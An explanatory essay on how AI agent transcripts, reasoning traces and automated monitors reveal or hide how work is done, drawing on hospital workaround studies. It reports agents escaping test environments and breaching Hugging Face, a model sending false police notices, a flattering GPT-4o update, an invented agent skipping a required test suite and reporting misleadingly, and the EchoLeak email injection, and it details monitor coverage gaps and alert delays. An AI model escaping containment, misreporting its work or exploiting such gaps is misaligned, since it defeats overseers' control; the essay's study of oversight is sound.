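# Agent transcripts and reasoning traces as evidence of how work is actually done

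## Why managers rarely see how work is done, and why agents seemed different

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined from work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is what people, especially those at a distance, assume about how work is or should be done. Work-as-done is how somebody actually does it, on one occasion or routinely. Researchers developed the terms for human workers in places such as hospitals and air traffic control, where the people who write the rules and plan the shifts often know little about what the workers actually do. The terms now also apply to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. An agent works in text, and the software around it can store that text as it works. An organisation that read the stored text might come to know its agents' work much better than it has ever known its employees' work.

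### The task and the activity

In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Erik Hollnagel (2017) described work-as-imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should be done. He traced the idea to French ergonomics, citing Ombredane and Faverge's 1955 book *L'analyse du travail*. Ergonomists came to separate the task, which is the goal and procedure an organisation sets, from the activity, which is what a worker does to meet them under the conditions of the day. For example, a nurse's task might be to give the eight o'clock medicines in the prescribed way, while her activity that morning includes finding a free computer and deciding what to do about a patient who is asleep. In *The importance of understanding work-as-done*, Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023) list Leplat and Hoc's 1983 account of this distinction among the roots of the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done.

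Managers have often treated any difference between planned and actual work as the worker's fault. Hollnagel finds this attitude in the work studies of Taylorism, the "scientific management" movement, and again in modern quality management. Both assumed that the plan was right and that whatever people did instead was less effective. He objects that a plan also rests on assumptions about the conditions in which the work will take place. Makers of computer chips and medicines can hold those conditions nearly constant, at considerable cost. Most other organisations cannot, so their staff adjust as they go. Hollnagel wants managers to study these adjustments when the work succeeds as well as when it fails.

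Hollnagel distinguishes between imagining one's own work, which he calls egocentric, and imagining the work of other people at another time and place, which he calls allocentric. Someone who plans her own day may find by noon that the plan was wrong, and she then changes the plan or what she is doing. Hollnagel thinks such errors are usually easy to repair because the planning and the work happen close together in time and space. People who write procedures for others typically do so away from the workplace, without up-to-date knowledge of everyday practice, and get little feedback to correct them. On this account, managers can be wrong about the work without being lazy or arrogant, because they lack the feedback that corrects people's ideas about their own jobs. Thompson and colleagues add that a manager's picture may date from when the manager held the post, in which case it was once accurate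 and the manager has seen nothing since to correct it.

Managers learn about work mostly through talk and paperwork. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and human factors specialist, calls this work-as-disclosed, meaning what people say or write about work and how they say or write it. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) gives several reasons why it tends to differ from work-as-done. For example, the speaker may not know the work well, may struggle to convey its technical details, or may fear the consequences of being frank. In *Proxies for work-as-done* (2020), Shorrock argues that nearly every attempt to understand work relies on stand-ins of this kind. In slides on the website of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA, 2022), he says that work-as-done "can never be fully understood", but that an observer can get closer to it by combining several stand-ins.

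### Why human work stays hidden

Managers' distance from the work is much of the reason they rarely see how it is done. A surgeon gives an example in HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a set of short reports by healthcare staff in an air traffic safety magazine. Operating theatres that use lasers must have a written safety policy. A supervisor from a distant site who doesn't know local practice normally writes it when the hospital buys the laser, and nobody updates it afterwards. Where the policy is impractical, the theatre team works around it, but when the supervisor visits, the team assures him that everyone follows every rule. If an accident then happens, the hospital judges the team by the rules that nobody was following. An intensive care doctor in the same collection counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisation. Of these, 28% were out of date,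 and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, even counting views by their authors. These individual accounts show how written rules and actual practice can diverge without managers seeing it, but they cannot establish how common this is.

The team's solution in the laser example is a workaround, a practice that departs from the prescribed procedure to get past an obstacle. Workarounds almost never appear in official documents, because the documents prescribe something else, and the people who use them don't always think them worth mentioning. Shorrock (2017), in *The archetypes of human work*, notes that such adjustments can become unremarkable to insiders, and an insider asked to describe the job will then leave them out without meaning to conceal anything.

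Skilled workers also do things they cannot put into words, and occasionally things they do not know they are doing. A consultant nurse writing in HindSight gives an example from cardiac arrests. Observational data show that practitioners, usually anaesthetists, almost always force too much air into the patient's lungs during resuscitation. When asked, they can explain clearly why this is harmful. But they do not notice themselves doing it and usually do not realise afterwards that they did, so interviewing them would not reveal it.

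Finally, people can face consequences for being candid about how they work. In *Mind the Gap*, Shorrock (2021) uses "taboo" for work that people do but do not disclose, and that is usually absent from both the rules and other people's idea of the job. One of his examples is preparing intravenous injections. A pharmacist in HindSight explains that guidelines require staff to prepare each injection immediately before giving it, but short-staffed wards sometimes prepare doses early or put an unused one aside for later. The ERA slides attribute almost all non-disclosure to fear of consequences. That is a practitioner's judgement, offered without data, and as the anaesthetists show, people sometimes stay silent for other reasons.

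### A hospital record that was complete and misleading

The fullest evidence comes from *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025), a study of how nurses in two Australian teaching hospitals felt about working around an electronic medication system. The system lists each patient's prescribed drugs and records every dose. The researchers first mapped the process each hospital intended, drawing on policy documents, training sessions and the staff who had installed the system. They then observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards, shadowing a nurse in 61 of them, and compared what they saw with the map. They also ran interviews and focus groups. The study had 113 participants in all.

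Nurses were supposed to wheel a computer to the bedside, check the patient's identity against the screen, give the medicine and sign for it immediately. The researchers saw nurses leave the computer in the corridor and memorise the list, or prepare medicines for several patients at once and tell the cups apart by bed numbers written on alcohol wipes. Some of this had a sound clinical reason. One nurse left the computer outside a room because she judged that spreading resistant bacteria on it was more dangerous than skipping a check. She and her colleagues then invented other checks to compensate.

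Several of the workarounds altered the record. Nurses gave a drug before the system made it available and signed for it later, or signed first and gave it afterwards. For drugs that needed a witness at the bedside, the second nurse sometimes signed during preparation and never went to the patient. When a dose was more than an hour overdue, nurses marked it as "delayed", which removed the alert. At one hospital that alert appeared next to the patient's name on the ward list, where colleagues could easily work out who was responsible, and nurses there described it as a sign of personal failure. A manager who read every entry would have found an orderly account in which some of the times were wrong and some of the witnesses had not been at the bedside. The published list of workarounds gives examples without frequencies, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the entries were false.

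Asking the nurses would have helped only partly. Many lowered their voices or called their own practice "naughty", and some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers had routinely observed. The nurses believed that management sometimes expected them to break policy and knowingly ignored it when they did. One casual nurse, who might have to hold the ward's keys even though policy forbade it, expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong.

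Judging by its ethics approval numbers, the fieldwork appears to date from about 2010, well before its publication. Newer work gives no sign that the problem has gone away. *Navigating safety in practice*, a 2026 study of medication in Norwegian home care, reports a persistent tension between guidelines that assume a linear process and days full of interruptions and changed prescriptions. But observing work has become easier. Debono and colleagues had to put an observer on the ward for between two and a half and nine hours at a time, whereas Thompson and colleagues point out that video and organisational data now let researchers study practice without being there. Agents seem to take this as far as it can go, because the software they work in also records what they do.

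### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find out why the nightly sales report has stopped arriving and fix it. The model receives the request as text, along with the company's standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. It cannot open a file by itself, so it makes a tool call, which is a single action on something outside itself. The model writes a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what the tool should act on, such as a command to display last night's error messages. Ordinary software then runs the command and returns the output to the model as text.

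The model now has the request, its own command and the error messages as input, and it writes the next step. It may open the program that builds the report, change a line and run it to see whether the report appears. A long task can take hundreds of such rounds. At the end the agent messages the manager, perhaps to say that a supplier had renamed a column in its data and that the report works again. This message is work-as-disclosed in the strict sense, the worker's own account of how the work went, and a busy manager may read nothing else.

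The model also writes text before many of its steps, addressed to nobody, about what the error might mean and what to try next. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The transcript is the stored sequence of the whole run: the instructions, the reasoning if the company keeps it, the tool calls, their results and the messages. Companies accumulate many long transcripts, so developers build monitors to read them. A monitor is usually another language model, and it flags some transcripts for attention, such as one in which the agent made its repair by switching off the failing check.

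### The hopeful argument

The reasons that human work stays hidden seem to apply less to agents. Distance matters much less, because a manager in another country can read a transcript a second after the event, and anyone with access to the file can get the feedback that Hollnagel found missing from allocentric imagining. A workaround leaves the same trace as an approved step. If an agent copies a file that it should have left alone, the copy command is in the transcript even if no procedure mentions it. An agent also has no physical skills that it can't describe, since it acts on the outside world only by writing text that a machine can execute. And it has no separate reporting step in which to admit or omit what it did, because the software stores the same text that causes the action. A nurse, by contrast, gives the medicine and then makes the entry, and the two can differ.

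Reasoning traces appear to give employers something they have never had before, an account written while the agent is choosing between alternatives, before it acts, and obtained without interrupting the work. People's explanations of their own conduct are unreliable, and a manager usually hears them after the outcome is known. Automated monitors then remove the last practical obstacle, the shortage of observers. A research team can follow nurses for 91 shifts, but a company with enough computing power could in principle have every step of every agent read the same day, including successes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

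This is a strong argument, and its first part is close to a plain description of how agents work. But it infers that managers will know how the work is done because a record exists, and the hospitals had a record too. Five conditions must all hold for that inference to work. Perfect storage, for example, doesn't help a manager if nobody opens the files. The following sections discuss each condition in turn.

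1. The software records the work. The transcript has to contain the actions that mattered, including the effects of programs that the agent starts and leaves running.

2. Somebody reads the record. A monitor may do most of the reading, but a transcript that neither a person nor a monitor opens is in the position of the policies that the intensive care doctor counted.

3. The reasoning is informative. Tool calls show what the agent did and often leave open why. If the trace reports what in fact led to the action, the reader learns the reason. If it is only a plausible accompaniment, the reader has another piece of work-as-disclosed and may mistake it for something better. A log of actions would keep some value even then, so a failure here costs less than a failure to record or to read.

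4. The agent does not shape the record. The nurses who cleared overdue alerts were responding to a display that their colleagues could see. The hopeful argument assumes that nothing comparable happens to an agent whose developers read its reasoning and then train or correct it on the strength of what they find.

5. Someone revises their picture of the work. The managers who turned a blind eye on the Australian wards, if the nurses were right about them, did not lack information. A transcript can supply the feedback that allocentric imagining lacks, but a manager still has to change a plan, a rule or an expectation because of it.

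## What a transcript contains and what it leaves out

Several systems write parts of a transcript, and the firm's settings determine how much of it is kept. The software that connects the model to its tools, which developers call scaffolding, also assembles the text that the model receives. Knowing which system wrote a line helps a reader judge what the line is evidence of.

### The parts of a transcript

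A full transcript opens with the system instructions, the text that the scaffolding places before every task. The firm that deploys the agent usually writes them, though model developers write them for their own products. They contain the rules and describe the agent's role, so they are the part of the transcript closest to work-as-imagined, and a reader can check them to see whether the agent had a given rule at all. They can also explain otherwise puzzling behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a proposal for investigating accidents involving agents, recalls that in May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, a change to the system instructions had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A user could have read one of those conversations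 in full without finding the cause.

The user's request comes next, written by a person or another program. It establishes what somebody asked for, which may differ from what they wanted, but not always who asked. The software company Redpanda sells a system that records agents' work, and its customer guide, *See What Your Agent Did*, warns that when customers run agents on their own software, nothing checks the user name attached to each request. For agents that Redpanda runs itself, the system records the authenticated caller's email address.

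The model writes both the reasoning and the tool calls in a transcript. The reasoning may help explain why the agent took a step, and the tool calls show what it did. A call shows more if the transcript keeps its arguments, which specify what the tool should act on. For example, the same call might appear as "ran these 48 tests" with its arguments and "ran the tests" without them.

Tool results come from the tools rather than the model, which makes them a useful check on the agent's own account. They also show what information the agent had when it took its next step. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that usually looks up a shopper's past orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when the order system refuses further requests. The advice alone might look careless, but the failed lookup explains it. The scaffolding, which passes tool results to the model, can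 also lose part of a result, as when a programming agent fails to fix a bug because some of the error messages never reached it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want firms to log the inputs and outputs of each component, not only those of the model.

When agents work together, the transcript may also contain the messages that models write to each other. These show how the agents divided the task and what information each one had about it. The model also writes the final report, which is the agent's work-as-disclosed.

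The scaffolding adds times and identifiers throughout the transcript, and an investigator needs them to put events from several logs in order. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into the design of the system, the circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They count the times and identifiers, along with the reasoning and the actions, as evidence about all three.

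### An invented example

A company uses an agent to fix its billing software. The system instructions say that the full test suite, which automatically checks the whole program, must finish before the agent commits a change to the shared code. An employee asks the agent to correct invoices that show the wrong date. The agent rewrites the faulty line and starts the full suite, but the test tool stops the run at its ten-minute limit. The agent then runs the 48 invoice tests, which pass, and commits the change.

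| Part of the transcript | Text | What it reveals | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Run the full test suite before every commit." | What the company expected | That the suite takes longer than the tool allows |
| Tool calls and results | Full suite: stopped after 10 minutes. Invoice tests: 48 passed. Commit: accepted. | What the agent ran, and that it committed without a full run | Why it settled for part of the suite |
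| Reasoning | "The full suite exceeds the limit. I only changed invoice dates, so the invoice tests should cover it." | A reason, and the assumption behind it | Whether that reason produced the choice |
| Final report | "I fixed the invoice dates. The tests pass." | The result, as the agent presents it | That the full suite never finished |

Nothing in the report is strictly false, but an employee who read only the report would probably assume that the agent had followed the rule. The tool calls make it clear that it hadn't. A reader still can't tell from the transcript why the company allows ten minutes for a suite that needs longer, or whether its human programmers skip the full run too. If they do, the agent is using the office's usual workaround, and a manager who corrects only the agent will leave the problem in place.

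### Reasoning that the customer cannot read

The table gives the agent's reasoning in its own words. A company that rents a model from one of the large developers normally can't get those words. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for customers who build on Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. By default, newer models return an empty field where the reasoning would be, though the customer can request a summary written by a different model. Each response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can't read it, but their software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it.

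The other large developers do much the same. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of the models it hosts and provides a summary only on request. It may also require customers to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers receive only the final output by default and can request summaries, while the internal reasoning is encrypted. Customers pay for all the reasoning, including what they cannot read, and can see how much of it there was.

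Anthropic returned the full text of the reasoning for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. When it began to summarise the reasoning of its Claude 4 models, it invited customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. A firm can also get raw reasoning from some models that it can run on its own computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software can return the raw reasoning of gpt-oss models, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

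The developers give customers brief reasons. Anthropic's guide gives the reason as "preventing misuse", and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives only "for safety". OpenAI gave a fuller account when it released its o1 models in 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI hoped one day to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It argued that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so it could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies. It therefore did not want users to see that reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) repeats that unrestricted reasoning might break the company's rules on misuse if users saw it, and proposes using a separate model to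 summarise or clean it.

If this argument is right, the policy that keeps the reasoning useful to the developer's monitors also keeps it from the firms that deploy the agents. Some people outside the developer might still be able to read the raw text safely. The argument about what users should see hardly applies to an auditor or a customer's safety team, since they are not members of the public. OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons in 2024, and competitive advantage would count against releasing even harmless reasoning. The company still worries about distillation, in which someone trains a model on the output of a better one. According to its current guide, one of its safeguards is to remove earlier reasoning when a customer switches to a less capable model or to another organisation's account.

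A summary may be enough for a customer who wants to know roughly what an agent is doing, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but customers cannot check this because the original is encrypted. In the invented example, a summary might read "Chose relevant tests after a timeout". That would be accurate, but it would leave out the agent's assumption that it had changed only invoice dates, which a programmer would most want to check.

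Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, telling the person watching what the model has found and what it will do next. When a customer asks for summaries, Anthropic delivers these updates in the same form as the summarised reasoning, so the customer cannot tell them apart. But the updates are written for an audience, as a report is, and the reasoning is not. A reader who mistakes an update for reasoning may take work-as-disclosed for something more candid. Asking the agent to set out its reasoning in its answer does not solve the problem, because several recent Claude models may refuse. Anthropic labels this refusal "reasoning_extraction".

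A missing reasoning trace doesn't show that anyone removed it, because the model may not have produced any. At Anthropic's usual setting, the model controls how much it reasons and can skip reasoning altogether for a simple request.

### What the agent still had in front of it

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A task that runs for hours can outgrow this window, so the software condenses the earlier part of the run, which developers call compaction, and the agent continues from the shorter version. An OpenAI service replaces the earlier text with an encrypted item that keeps the key facts and reasoning, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". xAI also condenses long conversations into an encrypted item and leaves out the longer tool output.

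A firm that saves each message as it arrives still has the full record after compaction, but it may not know what the agent was working from. Suppose a user begins a long task by telling an agent not to alter the customer database, and six hours later the agent alters it. The complete transcript contains the instruction, but it may not show whether the agent still had the instruction and went against it, or had lost it in compaction. The two problems need different fixes, and a reader who assumes the agent still had everything earlier in its transcript will sometimes blame the wrong one.

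Good logging can narrow this gap. When an agent reports that it condensed its context, Redpanda marks that point in the transcript and records how many whole messages the agent dropped and how much text there was before and after. A transcript without a marker may come from an agent that never condensed its context or from one that didn't report it.

Changing models partway through a task can have a similar effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both discard earlier reasoning that the new model is unable or not allowed to use, so the new model continues without some of the reasoning behind the steps already taken.

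### Activity that never reaches the transcript

An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent with its own instructions and context. The main transcript might contain only the request and the answer. In Redpanda's system, a reader can open the delegation and see the message the sub-agent received, its tool calls and its response. Conversations recorded before Redpanda stored the link between a delegation and the sub-agent's activity show the delegation as an ordinary tool call. When the customer's own software runs the agent, Redpanda can show only what that software exports, and some software omits the model's individual steps or the arguments of tool calls.

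Redpanda's guide describes one supplier's own product, so it can't establish how most firms log sub-agents. It does show that a delegation appears in full only if somebody has connected the sub-agent's record to the main agent's. Otherwise, the main agent's transcript includes the sub-agent's report on its work but no record of the work itself.

The firm also chooses how much to record. Redpanda offers a metadata-only mode, which keeps the name, outcome and duration of each tool call but not the arguments or results. In the invented example, such a record would contain two test runs and a commit. It would not show that the second run covered only the invoice tests, and a manager might well conclude that the agent had repeated the full suite until it passed. Another setting turns recording off. Firms have good reasons to record less, since full transcripts can contain customers' private information,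 and Redpanda advises giving access only to people who need it. But nobody can recover the missing details later.

Even a full log contains only what passed through the agent as text. If the agent sends an email, the result may be a line confirming that the mail system accepted it. The transcript doesn't show whether anyone read the email or acted on it unless a reply comes back. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. A complete transcript of such a run would include the commands, but it would show the state of the computer afterwards only if the agent checked it and the computer could still respond.

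For this reason the paper recommends that firms record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, for example the contents of a shopping cart. It also notes that a record can omit relevant events from the past. A web-browsing agent may leave a log of screenshots, which need not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session, even though that acceptance can affect the present task.

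Conditions in the organisation are harder to capture because often nobody has written them down. The transcript of the bug fix contains the ten-minute limit but doesn't show whether, for example, the finance department refused to pay for faster test machines or the team leader told everyone last spring not to wait for the suite. Hollnagel's point about the assumptions behind a plan applies here too. When these conditions get in the way of an agent following a plan, the transcript records what happened, but a manager still has to ask people how the conditions arose.

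### Who can see which parts

The evidence about a single run is usually spread over several organisations. The model's developer can have the raw reasoning, details of the model's training and a history of changes, but it knows little about the business where the agent works. It may also keep the text only briefly. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. OpenAI still offers such an arrangement, and returns the encrypted reasoning to the customer. The only lasting copy of an agent's reasoning may then be held by a customer that cannot decrypt it.

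The deploying firm has its own system instructions, the tool calls and results if it chose to keep them, and at best a summary of the reasoning. It can also inspect the changed code and the test tool's settings, and question the people who work with the agent, none of which a developer can do from its own servers. For the invented bug fix, the firm is much better placed than the developer to learn why the rule failed. Ezell and colleagues note that individual users may be the only ones who know which permissions they gave an agent or which programs they had installed, and suggest that developers ask them.

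An outside investigator starts with much less. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported it and Microsoft repaired it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public notices what could happen, but not why the model complied. Copilot might have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or distinguished them and complied anyway. To get further, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's output and reasoning, and the history of changes to its defences.

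Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain anything like this, because they depend on news stories and voluntary reports. The paper asks developers and deploying firms to keep complete logs and give investigators access when an incident warrants it, with redacted versions for ordinary reports. It also asks them to provide what is needed to rerun the incident, including the exact model version, its settings and, in serious cases, access to the scaffolding code and the model itself. The paper considers governments better placed than databases to obtain this material, because regulators can compel firms to hand it over, but in August 2025 it described those arrangements as still emerging.

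Even full access to a model and its records may not explain its behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI had the logs, the model and its full training history, but still offered only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem in combination.

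## How much of the record is read, and by whom

An organisation that runs agents on a large scale cannot employ enough people to read all the agents' transcripts and reasoning traces. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of transcripts from its own coding agents in about five months. Reading ten million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person almost 1,000 years of full-time work. Models therefore do nearly all the reading, and the people responsible for the agents see only the small part that the models pass on.

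### From the first screening to a person

The monitor that OpenAI described in March was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most capable models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls, and OpenAI said that the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts over the five months, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. That is about seven conversations a day, and at most one transcript in 10,000. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming.

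OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, along with some that nobody had reported. This is good evidence of how well the monitor catches the kinds of misbehaviour that employees notice, but weak evidence of how well it catches anything subtler, because the comparison would not include cases that both missed.

OpenAI described a larger system on 29 October 2026, after its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the new system has four layers, which spend little computing power on most activity and much more on whatever looks suspicious.

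The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that don't read the transcript but look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, reports that probes protected models against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety rules) with orders of magnitude less computation than classifiers built from language models. OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms as a result. It is still assessing whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article in a Spanish-language technology publication, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Internal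 traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes directly to the second layer, as do the training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models.

In the second layer, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls for signs of deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. The reviewer runs at set points during the work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for training runs and internal Codex traffic.

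If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, including text from before that agent condensed its context, and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. In a long run, this may be the first time any part of the system reads the transcript from the beginning. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, where somebody may have to intervene, and for alignment, where the behaviour may deserve study even though it poses no immediate danger.

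The fourth layer applies only to sensitive work, such as training, evaluations and internal Codex use. It compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs and reports of earlier incidents, which can reveal effects the transcript omits. A security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. The highest-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts automatically pause the agents' work.

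### How soon a person looks

OpenAI's review process worked in one live case in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today notes that this let the team investigate while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

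OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI ran the test itself and had expanded the monitors in response to the same incident. They may do less well with a new one.

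A fast alert also helps only if somebody sees it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does not alert staff around the clock for all work because of false alarms. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models reach staff at night. Other alerts reach them during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. Evaluations appear to fall under the working-hours rule, and the Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation. If an alert from an evaluation came at six on a Friday evening and nobody saw it until nine on Monday morning, it would wait 63 hours, about twice the warning time found in the replay. An automatic pause would solve this where it applies, and OpenAI says it is working on one that stops the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

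Anthropic's monitors check stored transcripts of internal use after the event. According to a comparison of three developers in Diario TI (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's account of its risks in October 2026 and found that human review lagged by days. The same article relays a report of a much longer delay, in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false notice to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and the company discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later.

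Earlier warnings don't necessarily prompt anyone to act, either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The published response times are measured from an alert, so they exclude signs that nobody treated as an alert.

### Two figures for OpenAI's coverage

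In March OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profit safety groups, later examined the system from inside the company. They estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, CNA reported in October. The two figures may both be right, because they measure different things.

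OpenAI's figure covers coding and excludes a remainder of less than 0.1%, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. The evaluators' estimate covers agent traffic from the stronger models, whether or not it is coding, and describes the system up to 21 July, four months after OpenAI's March figure. OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 as its monitor in March, so much of the traffic in the later estimate probably came from models that the March figure did not include. A share of conversations can also differ from a share of text, since one long run may contain as much text as hundreds of short ones.

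Monitors also may not read all eligible traffic. The evaluators found that a fault may have left about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor unreviewed between May and July. If the same proportion were missing from all eligible traffic, which nobody has shown, the share that a monitor read would fall to between 68% and 85%.

None of this would have helped a manager who wanted to know about the Hugging Face agents, because they were running an internal cybersecurity evaluation where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. A figure for coding traffic could be accurate and still leave out the activity that mattered most that summer.

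The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system. They worked on OpenAI's premises between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators found several weaknesses that could have left agents' activity unmonitored, but they did not verify OpenAI's repairs. METR first passed on OpenAI's statement that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards. METR corrected its notice on 29 October, and OpenAI now says that one repair is still in progress.

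In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI widened its earlier claim, saying that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements that can give four outside assessors, including METR, access to its monitoring systems. Another of the four, Apollo Research, plans to spend four months on questions that include whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

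Firms that buy access to the models depend more on their own staff to review flagged cases. OpenAI monitors some external use of its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user information about the problem, and a business customer can have alerts sent to its security team. A customer's agreement may forbid OpenAI to store data, which can leave the monitor with less of the conversation to read.

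### Anthropic's sample

Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors operate, but it publishes no percentages. Its August 2026 risk report gives a sampling rate of 0.2%, or one transcript in 500, for part of its traffic. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), points out that all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in the traffic sampled at this rate. The commentary also mentions an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored automatically, so there were no transcripts from that employee's agents to sample.

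At both companies, agents caused serious trouble where monitors had little or no coverage. Both sets of incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests that the companies had meant to isolate from the outside world. The companies may have seen less need to watch agents they believed were contained. If so, they collected the least information about the work they assumed was safe.

METR's October review concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of the safeguards. Anthropic had by then extended its monitoring coverage. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that after-the-event monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents.

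### Two illustrative calculations

Coverage doesn't measure how well a monitor detects problems in what it reads. Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for controlling its own agents treats coverage, detection and response time as separate measures, and a company needs all three. Detection is the hardest to judge from outside. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It reports that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two related models. Its October account gives no detection rates, so the numbers below are invented.

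Suppose a company has ten million transcripts, 100 of which contain something serious. A monitor reads every transcript and flags 90% of the serious ones and 0.1% of the rest.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

A person who opened these alerts in random order would find about one serious case in every 112. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take roughly 1,700 hours, or a year's work for one person. False alerts far outnumber true ones, even though the monitor's error rate is very low, because there are about 100,000 harmless transcripts for every serious one. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million while the monitor still caught as many serious cases.

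This is why OpenAI puts an investigating agent between the reviewer and the staff. Suppose that the investigator keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones:

| Transcripts | In total | Flagged by the reviewer | Kept by the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 100 |

People now receive about 181 alerts, and nearly half of them are true. But 19 of the 100 serious cases never reach anyone, up from ten before. The real loss could be greater, because the investigator may also be likely to dismiss transcripts that the reviewer only just flagged. One finding in *AI safety at the frontier* also suggests caution. In tests of pre-release model audits, automated auditors working alone missed subtle sabotage, and people had to read transcripts by hand to catch it.

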